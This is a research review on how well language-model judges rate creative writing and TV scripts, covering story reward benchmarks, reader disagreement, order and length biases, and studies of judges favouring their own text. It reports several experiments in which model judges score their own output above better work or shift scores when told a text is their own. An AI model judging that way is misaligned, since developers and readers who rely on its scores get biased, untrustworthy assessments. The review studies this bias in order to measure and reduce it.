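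StoryRMB's labels have a different problem, which is that people ranked all the candidates themselves in only 230 of the 1,133 sets. In another 394, four language models drafted the ranking and people checked it. If a checker couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. The remaining 509 sets each contain a human-written story that the researchers assumed was the best of the four. Annotators only had to confirm this, and the researchers dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure. The researchers don't seem to have dropped any sets because an annotator preferred a model's story, which is surprising, since general readers often prefer AI text in blind comparisons.

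A side experiment suggests that the models' drafts had a large influence. Xia and colleagues had a language model score each story, which is a standard method. It picked the labelled winner in 94% of the sets that contained only model-written stories, but in 54% of those with a human-written winner. Individual readers rarely agree with one another close to 94% of the time, so on the sets with only model-written stories, the method was probably agreeing largely with other language models.

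StoryReward has clearly learned something useful about stories, but little of it can be traced to readers' choices. Xia and colleagues replaced the roughly 6,000 training pairs based on readership with an equal number in which a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller one's. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.9%, a drop about the size of the sampling error. Replacing the pairs in which a language model had deliberately made a human-written story worse lowered accuracy by five points.

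Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had twenty language models write pieces in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. To remove easy clues about which piece was better, they screened out bad grammar, factual errors and large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity, style and emotional effect. The test included only pairs where at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece and the scores differed by at least one point. On the resulting 1,800 pairs, in English and Chinese, standard reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and untrained judges 53.9%. Two of the reward models have nearly identical English results, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out changes the average by less than a point.

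These scores suggest that general-purpose judges mostly detect mistakes and have little basis for choosing between two competent pieces. Noisy labels could also produce low scores, but one small reward model that writes out its reasoning reached 81.8% in English, so the labels did contain a pattern that a model could learn. Its success is hard to explain, because a similar model of the same size scored 57%, and in LitBench written reasoning made the trained judge worse.

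On English plays and scripts, the category closest to television, 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. Guessing would have done better, so these judges seem to have shared a taste that the annotators did not. On Chinese scripts, however, 13 of the 14 scored above 50%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 23 English pairs and about 11 Chinese ones, which is too few to settle much, so a developer of a script judge should test on many more scripts.

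### Judges released since

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on 526 of the pairs from Ying and colleagues' test. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 on 55.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 58.4% and GLM-5.1 on 59.1%. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B did better than all of them, with 61.6%, or 63.9% when it reasoned first. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2%, but the other judges' scores stayed level or fell slightly. Stronger models have come out since, but they seem to have no public scores on these tests.

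Some of the errors came from the order in which the stories were shown rather than from taste. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-5.2 reversed its verdict in 46.0% of pairs when the order changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 in 10.6%. A judge that reverses its verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders, so each such pair contributes 50% to its average. If every comparison produced a verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent, and GPT-5.2 on about 55%. Discarding verdicts that change with the order would therefore improve agreement a lot for some judges and hardly at all for others.

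Chen and colleagues found no drop in judges' accuracy on longer pieces of creative writing, and some judges did better on them. This is mildly encouraging for judging episodes, but judging one long piece doesn't test whether a judge can follow a running joke across a series.

A model's scores for single qualities can agree with readers less than its overall verdicts do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model and human ratings of stories written by people. For surprise, the rank correlation was 0.01, so the model's scores were almost unrelated to people's. This matters for television because cliffhangers and reversals depend on surprise. The model's agreement with people was weak even on the seven qualities where the correlation was statistically significant.

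*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on AI and narrative, reports that model and human rankings correlate highly for story-writing systems but moderately to weakly for individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the noise. A developer could therefore trust such a judge more to choose between two writer models than between two episodes. The survey also mentions a 2025 study by Deering and Penn that found no advantage in fine-tuning a judge on human story ratings, so LitBench's 20-point gain may not carry over elsewhere.

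### How far readers agree with one another

Disagreement among readers limits how often any judge can match them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports agreement scores of 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts. Suppose that in every pair of excerpts, a share m of readers prefers the more popular one. The best possible judge always picks that excerpt, so it matches a random reader with probability m. Two random readers match each other with probability m² + (1 − m)². If chance agreement is 50%, a score of 0.08 means that two general readers match 54% of the time, which makes m about 0.64. The best judge would therefore match a general reader about 64% of the time and, by the same calculation, an expert about 82% of the time. These limits are lower if some pairs divide readers more evenly than others.

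LitBench's 56.4% looks better given this disagreement. If its crowd workers disagreed as much as these general readers, even a perfect judge could have matched them at most 64% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to the 78% on Reddit stories, because there the judge had to match the total of many votes rather than one person's choice.

Human agreement is sometimes higher. In one study covered by the survey, people rating the psychological depth of stories reached an agreement of 0.72. Model ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, and at 0.68 for empathy. Agreement and correlation aren't strictly comparable, but these results suggest that people agree more when a rating has a specific definition, and that the models had room to improve.

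Low agreement is also common outside fiction. According to *SlopBench* (2026), Garbacea and colleagues studied 115 people who had voted in a public comparison of chatbots, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's votes. The individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different rating method gave 0.43, so the result depends heavily on the method. Either way, a reward model trained on pooled votes may serve many people poorly.

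Experts and general readers also differ in what they look for. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The writers preferred the human excerpts in 82.7% of comparisons with AI models working from a prompt. This result is not independent confirmation of the split between experts and general readers, because the experiment appears to be the one behind *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. But *The Reader is the Metric* lists earlier studies with the same split, in which average readers rated AI texts above human ones and literary experts did the opposite.

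The experts' preference changed when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Experts then chose its imitations of that author over human writers' attempts 62% of the time. General readers' preference for the AI excerpts grew stronger, with the odds ratio for quality rising from 1.82 to 5.42. The experts' agreement with one another rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

A likely reason is that experts had been reacting to the habits of AI prose. Before the fine-tuning, they were much less likely to choose an excerpt that detection software identified as AI-written. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the software missed 97% of the AI excerpts, and the effect largely disappeared. A reward model trained on the experts' earlier choices might have learned to spot the AI style of 2024. Its scores could have been useful until a writer model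 avoided the clichés and made much of what the reward model had learned irrelevant.

### From other writers' stories to one's own

In self-judging, the judge compares several stories by the same writer model, which are probably closer in quality than stories by different people, so they are harder to rank. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 78% accuracy corresponds to a typical score difference of about 1.27 between the two stories. If the writer model's drafts differ by half as much, the same judge would be right 65% of the time, and if they differ by a quarter as much, 58%. This may partly explain why LitBench's judge did so much worse on stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on stories from Reddit.

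A writer and judge that share parameters may also share blind spots. For example, the model may often write a worn-out ending and score it highly each time. Measuring the judge's agreement with readers on other writers' stories would not reveal this, because those writers may use that ending less often. Reinforcement learning also changes the writer, so after some rounds the judge is scoring stories unlike any in the original test. A developer would then have to measure the judge's agreement with readers again on the new stories.

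The best-of-16 test comes closest to having a model judge its own stories, since all the stories for a premise had the same author, but the judges were separate models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote some of StoryRMB's stories and later judged the whole set. Xia and colleagues do not report how often either model chose its own story over one that people preferred.

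## Whether model judges favour their own writing

A judge model may pick its own story over another model's because the story is better. It may instead recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. It may also favour text to which it assigns a high probability, and a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to anyone else's. Or it may favour model-written text in general, with no extra preference for its own.

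A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If the model's work is better, nothing needs fixing. Using a different model as judge would remove favouritism based on recognition and might reduce a bias towards predictable text, but it wouldn't help if all models share a taste that viewers lack. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on summaries, chat answers, code and medical advice, only occasionally on stories or story plans, and apparently never on television episodes.

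### Recognition and predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then compared its summaries with those of another model or a person, once to pick the better summary and once to pick its own. If two models compare the same pairs of their summaries and agree about quality, the shares of votes they give their own summaries add up to 100%. In this experiment the shares added up to more, so at least one model in each pair of models overrated its own summaries.

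Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and other models 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it favoured them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same relationship. The training doesn't seem to have improved the summaries themselves, since judges chose those written after training over the earlier ones only 46% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the favouritism.

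The models also sometimes reversed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. GPT-4 did so 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Models' ability to recognise their own writing may not carry over to fiction. In an earlier experiment that Panickssery and colleagues cite, GPT-4 did worse than chance at picking out its own ten-sentence fables.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges' preferences with people's, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-percentage-point difference was the largest among eight judges. In one case, a user had asked for a list of blue items. People preferred the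 list without a disclaimer, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which opened with a statement that it couldn't see.

In the comparisons behind the 0.52, GPT-4 preferred its own answer only slightly more often than people did. It chose that answer in 2,012 of 2,238 comparisons (90%), while people chose it in 1,960 (88%). A judge could produce much the same pattern without favouring itself if it had learned that people usually prefer answers in this style.

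Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own writing because they find it predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprise per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about equally strong for the judges' own answers and other models' answers. This suggests that a judge may favour its own text only because that text is familiar. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they never tested the explanation on it.

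### Separating favouritism from quality

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) later tested whether judges are right to favour their own answers. On tasks with checkable answers, when strong models favoured their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. But the models sometimes favoured their own answer when it was worse.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model judge prefers its own bad answer to a better one. If a model answered a question badly, the question is probably hard for it, and it may also be guessing when it judges the answers. Guessing will often lead it to pick its own bad answer, which looks like favouritism. To test this, the researchers kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer. If the judge picks the replacement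 just as often, its own authorship made no difference.

Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers to general requests an average 37.6% chance of being the better one, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges rate other models' inferior answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

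Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary test from 2024. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. The samples were small (59 and 104 summaries), and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this reversal is weak evidence. But the original result now looks like doubtful evidence that models favour summaries because they recognise them as their own.

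Some self-preference remained after the control. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19. More of the bias tended to remain in larger models, which is a little worrying because developers prefer large models as judges.

An average across judges can also hide the fact that some favour their own answers and others favour other models' answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both display orders, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%.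 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, so it favoured other models' answers. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

The baseline corrects for judges swayed by the order of the answers, but not for answers that appeal to every judge. LongCat may write in a style that the other 19 judges would also have picked. Results for text generation, the category nearest to fiction, are hard to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. One table gives Gemma-3-27B a score of −0.12, while another lists it at 0.117 among the models that significantly favour themselves.

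Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose a winner on each of five criteria and then take a majority vote, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference.

### Judging by a list of criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own work when they only have to decide whether a text meets each criterion in a rubric. They used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. For each of 12 judges, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own work by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

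On instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but usually not by a statistically significant amount. On code the ratios were often much larger, and GPT-5's was 20. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were right, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake and is a poor guide to how often its scores would mislead a developer. Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to spot. When they sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest.

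A model that wrote faulty code because of a misunderstanding may overlook the fault for the same reason when it checks the code. This could produce high ratios even if the judge didn't recognise its own work. The result is equally bad for a developer, since training on these judgements would reinforce the misunderstanding.

Many criteria for fiction need judgement, and the nearest equivalent in the study was a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. On these, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model scored itself almost 11 points too high, while the two Llama judges were relatively strict with their own answers. Judges favoured their own answers more on communication than on accuracy, and comparatively little on following instructions. By analogy, a model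 may judge fairly reliably whether its own script ends with a cliffhanger, but less reliably whether the dialogue is moving.

Rubrics did reduce self-preference, which was much stronger when judges chose between two texts. A majority vote by judges from five model families reduced it further but didn't remove it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own text and with text length, and less strongly with perplexity. This suggests that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it rather than because they find it predictable, though a correlation across judges can't settle the question.

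### Telling a judge whose work it is reading

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed prose style from the comparison. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a pool of 200 one-sentence ideas about events, characters, settings and style. Each model picked 20 ideas that would work together in one story, and repeated the task 30 times. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could identify a model from its chosen ideas 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

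The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, with the name of the model that made each one hidden. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points above. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average bonus for a judge's own work was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

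With those two judges included, the bonus was 0.18, which was statistically significant. A more cautious analysis of all ten, which allowed each judge its own level of bias, again found no significant average bonus, but the bias typically varied by about half a point between judges. The result is good evidence against a bias common to all models, but much weaker evidence that any particular judge is fair.

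Labels had a clearer effect. The researchers took selections that a judge had scored about equally and told it that each was either its own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, and it didn't matter whether the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction, and most both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

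Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The label raised overall scores by about 0.2 but lowered feasibility scores, so it doesn't increase every score. In the main experiment, the researchers never had the stories written, and they didn't compare the scores with readers' opinions. Still, a prompt for a self-judging system can easily include a phrase such as "your previous episode", and a developer can avoid this bias by leaving it out.

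### Training a judge to recognise itself

A model could become biased if its training taught it to recognise its own text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked why earlier studies disagreed about whether models can do this. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. The results varied with the kind of text and the form of the question, and models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone.

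Models also tended to claim whichever text they considered better. In comparisons of two texts, how often a model identified its own text correlated closely with how often it rated that text better. A strong model can therefore appear to recognise its own work when it is only picking the better text and assuming that it wrote it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most models still identified their own text more often than chance when the other text came from a model of similar ability.

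The researchers then trained three small models to pick out their own text and had them rank answers to 805 general requests. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B usually moved its own answers down.

A further test makes it more plausible that recognition causes favouritism. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A general increase in sensitivity to style wouldn't obviously explain that gain. So recognition, or at least training a model to claim a style, can create favouritism, even though untrained judges in other studies often show little of it. Nobody has shown that training on story ratings teaches recognition, and St. Amand and colleagues didn't test creative writing.

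### A shared taste for model-written text

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people and a model judge scored stories by human and AI writers. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable, with the AI stories scoring significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 qualities and favoured the AI stories. The researchers describe this as self-preference, but comparing human and AI stories can't show whether a judge favours its own writing or AI writing in general.

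To separate these, several models have to judge one another's text as well as their own. Laurito and colleagues published such an experiment in 2025, on what they called AI–AI bias. Five models each described products, scientific papers and films that people had also described, then chose between the human and model-written descriptions. For products, they chose the model's description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did.

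Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data, which contain 21,828 valid choices. For each kind of item there are 25 combinations of a writer and a judge, and in five of them the two are the same model. Żatuchin split the share of choices won by writer i's text with judge j into parts:

share(i, j) = overall average + effect of writer i + effect of judge j + γ (only if i = j) + remainder

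The writer effect accounts for text that appeals to every judge, and the judge effect accounts for a general leaning towards model-written text. This leaves γ to measure the extra share that a model gives its own text. Because each judge is paired with each writer once, γ is the average of the five own-text shares minus the average of the other twenty. Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of matching the judges to the writers to see how large it could be by chance.

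| Descriptions of | Share won with the writer's own model | Share won with other models | Own-model premium (γ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Scientific papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The judges' overall preference for their own writing, 1.9 points, is small compared with the taste they share. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin estimates that the test would have detected a true self-preference of 5 points 97% of the time. The test can't rule out a self-preference of about 4 points.

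The order in which texts were shown could have hidden a judge's preference for its own writing, because some judges chose mostly by position. One picked the first description 92% of the time and another only 11%. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to be biased against its own product descriptions by almost 20 points, but this gap disappeared when Żatuchin kept only the items on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders. Order affected a model's own text and other models' text about equally in the four sets of comparisons where the records allowed this check.

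The film results are the closest to television, and they show the largest premium but are the least reliable. In one combination, GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid choice in 142 of the 500 film trials, and the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a true 5-point premium for films. The judges were also comparing plot summaries of existing films, so they could not pick the better story.

The five models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are also old, with none released after 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result is relevant to that business. If models shared a taste, one text could suit them all. The data are public, so others can check the calculation.

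### Why the results conflict

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers and their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The researchers found that quality did not explain this. The result is hard to reconcile with findings that models gave their own product descriptions 1.3 extra points and their own story ideas none.

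The findings conflict partly because studies use different comparisons. A model that prefers cautious medical answers will write them and rank them highly, and studies that compare it with other judges will count this as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues would count it only if the judge also treated its own bad answers better than other models' bad answers.

Self-preference may also depend on the kind of text. Two product descriptions present the same facts in different words, but two medical answers can give different advice, and a model will probably favour the same advice when judging as it gave when writing. Żatuchin gives a similar reason for a large own-model premium, 14.8 points, in an experiment where models chose between background passages for answering questions, which is that a model's own passage repeats what the model already treats as true. This would also fit GPT-5's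 leniency towards its own code, though it doesn't explain why Roytburg and colleagues found so little self-preference on mathematics.

Fiction has fewer facts to get wrong, but a model that keeps writing the same worn-out ending may approve of it for a similar reason. The only direct evidence comes from judges of written feedback on stories, and the bias it shows is mild. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8.

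### Typicality bias

If models share a preference for model-written text, they may have learned some of it from people. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, which is known as typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that raters favour answers that a base language model considers more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will have learned this preference too, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

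A small calculation shows how the bias narrows a writer. Suppose that readers' choices depend on a story's quality, q, and also slightly on its probability under the original model, p₀:

r(story) = q(story) + α × log p₀(story)

Training that maximises this reward, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the original model, leads to a writer whose probabilities are proportional to

p₀(story)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(story)/β)

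If the original model writes one of two equally good endings twice as often as the other, the trained model writes it four times as often as the other when α equals β, and eight times as often when α is twice β. The less common ending gradually disappears, although no reader thought it was worse.

Reward models can make this worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they may amplify faint patterns in people's choices. For fiction, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) lists typicality bias among the likely reasons that trained models write predictably.

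Training data could also cause models to repeat stock patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to post-train an open model. A model that has imitated thousands of these stories could produce another even without biased ratings.

### Whether post-training changes the judge as well as the writer

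If the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model score predictable writing higher, a model that judges its own work would favour its increasingly predictable output. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of open seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. In both families, a base model is trained first to imitate example answers and then on preferences, using DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

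Models from all seven stages wrote very short stories for ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. This produced 1,389 usable stories of up to 220 tokens. The researchers measured predictability as a reader model's average surprise per token,

surprise = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

where each probability takes account of the prompt and all earlier tokens. Leaving out the prompt would make short stories look strangely original, because any reader finds the first few tokens hard to guess. One "story" consisting only of the word "Silence" had scored 6.2 before the researchers corrected this.

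The other family's base model served as the reader for each model's stories, so no model measured its own writing. After training, OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising to the reader, and Zephyr's 24% to 25%. Zephyr's surprise score fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after the imitation stage, which means the reader's typical chance of guessing the next token rose from about 12% to 21%.

Most of this change came from imitation, and preference training didn't add to it. Work by Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Both results can be true, because Liu counted how many different answers a model gives to one question, and a model can write many different stories in equally predictable prose.

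The model at each stage then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured the probability that it would answer "A" or "B" when asked which story was better, averaged over both orders. They estimated how far this probability shifted towards a story for each unit of surprise, with length held fixed. The table shows the results and a check of whether the judge could tell a story from a copy with its words shuffled.

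| Stage | Change in surprise of its stories | Judge's shift per unit of surprise (points) | Picked the real story as "better" | Picked it as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 imitation | −9.2% | −4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr imitation | −24.9% | +2.3 | 88% | 13% |
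| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +7.6 | 98% | 40% |

A negative shift means that the judge leaned towards the more predictable story. OLMo-2's judges already did this before any post-training, and the tendency grew by only 1.2 percentage points per unit by the final stage. A typical pair differed by 0.4 units, so the judge's choice moved by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's judges moved slightly the other way. The estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, and the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

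This result doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who found that post-trained models favour predictable text more than people do. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training increases that preference, which a base model could already have. They also had no human choices to compare with the model judges' choices.

The result applies to a model's answers when someone asks it which story is better, not to the implicit reward described earlier, which comes from the change in a story's probability during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured a very similar quantity by comparing each story's surprise under a family's trained and base models. Surprise under the trained OLMo-2 model was 0.43 units per token higher than under the base model for the base model's stories, and 0.58 lower for the final model's stories. A developer who used those probabilities to judge stories would therefore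 reward the style that training had produced, so asking the model for a verdict seems safer.

### Failures on creativity, length and order

The judges failed on the creativity question in different ways. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whatever order the texts were in, so they scored close to 50%. After the imitation stage, Zephyr's judge preferred scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual". Changing the prompt format didn't help.

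Even when asked for the better story, the judges chose the one written for the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge like this could give a good mark to a well-written scene that belonged in another episode.

Length mattered more than predictability. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as seems likely, a story twice as long as its rival gained about 12 points with Zephyr's final judge and lost about 11 with OLMo-2's. The 220-token limit had cut off some of the longest stories mid-sentence, so OLMo-2's judges may have been right to mark them down. When the question was about creativity, training made the judges of both families favour longer stories. It also made OLMo-2's judges more dependent on the order of the stories.

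In the main experiment, each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so a judge might have favoured a story because it was predictable or because a better-trained model wrote it. The researchers tried to create fairer pairs by having the final Zephyr model write both stories. When they asked it for improbable stories, it wrote melodrama that was no less predictable. When they sampled unlikely tokens more often, the stories became less predictable but contradicted themselves. In one, a map showed a river that had supposedly not existed for centuries.

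The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that prefers predictable stories may therefore just be avoiding incoherent ones. A stronger writer might produce stories that are both surprising and coherent, which would make the same preference harder to defend. The stories were also shorter than a typical scene in an episode.

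### Choosing among a model's own drafts

The judges in this experiment never read stories by models from their own family, so the experiment tests whether judges favour predictable writing, but not whether they favour their own. A self-judging system could have both biases.

Some of these biases matter less when a model chooses only among its own drafts. If it adds 0.43 points to everything labelled as its own, every draft gets the same bonus and the ranking doesn't change. The bonus matters if the developer includes human-written scripts in the comparison, or keeps every draft that scores above a fixed mark.

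Biases towards features that vary between drafts still affect which draft a judge chooses. In the follow-up experiment, the researchers selected pairs of ordinary stories by the same writer for their difference in predictability, which was about 0.18 units of surprise. That difference would make OLMo-2's final judge about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story. Making a draft 25% longer would make Zephyr's final judge about 4 points more likely to choose it. A developer can correct for length by comparing drafts of similar length, and for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The bias towards predictable drafts is harder to notice, and even one or two points may add up if each round of training uses the drafts chosen in the previous round.

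## What theory predicts when a model selects its own training data

In a selection loop, a judge picks drafts, the developer trains the writer model on them, and the new model writes the next batch. The judge's biases and any good taste it has therefore act again in every round. Researchers have worked out mathematically how both effects build up. Most of their results treat a work of any length as an object with a score, so they apply to whole episodes as well as short stories if the assumptions hold.

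### What one round of selection can gain

A language model fixes the beginning of a story before it writes the end, while a judge reads the whole story. Suppose a model opens a story in a kitchen 60% of the time and on a train 40% of the time. The most likely continuation has a probability of 50% after the kitchen opening and 90% after the train opening. The most probable complete story is therefore set on the train, at 36% compared with 30% for the most probable kitchen story, even though the model usually starts in the kitchen.

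Real stories have hundreds of tokens, so there are far too many possible stories to compare them all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a quick method that always works, whereas calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Although probability is not the same as quality, this difference gives one reason why a model might be able to pick out a better story than it usually writes. The generation–verification gap is the amount by which the works a model selects from its own samples exceed its average work in quality.

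The simplest kind of selection is best-of-N, where the judge keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the gain. They rescale true quality, G, and the judge's score, P, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also assume that the drafts are independent and that G and P follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Quality then splits into a part that the judge can see and a part, Z, that it can't:

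G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Z is independent of the scores, so choosing the draft with the highest P neither raises nor lowers Z on average. That leaves

expected quality of the chosen draft = ρ × (expected highest of N draws)

The expected highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the draft it rates highest out of 16 will therefore be, on average, about 0.9 standard deviations better than the mean draft. The standard deviation here is the spread in quality among the model's own drafts, so if those are all about equally good, the gain is small in absolute terms.

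Under the same assumption, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 picks the better of two random drafts two-thirds of the time. By the earlier estimate, LitBench's judge might pick correctly 58% to 65% of the time when both drafts come from the same model. If Reddit votes are a fair measure of quality, that accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.45, and selecting the judge's top-scored draft out of 16 would improve quality by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations on average.

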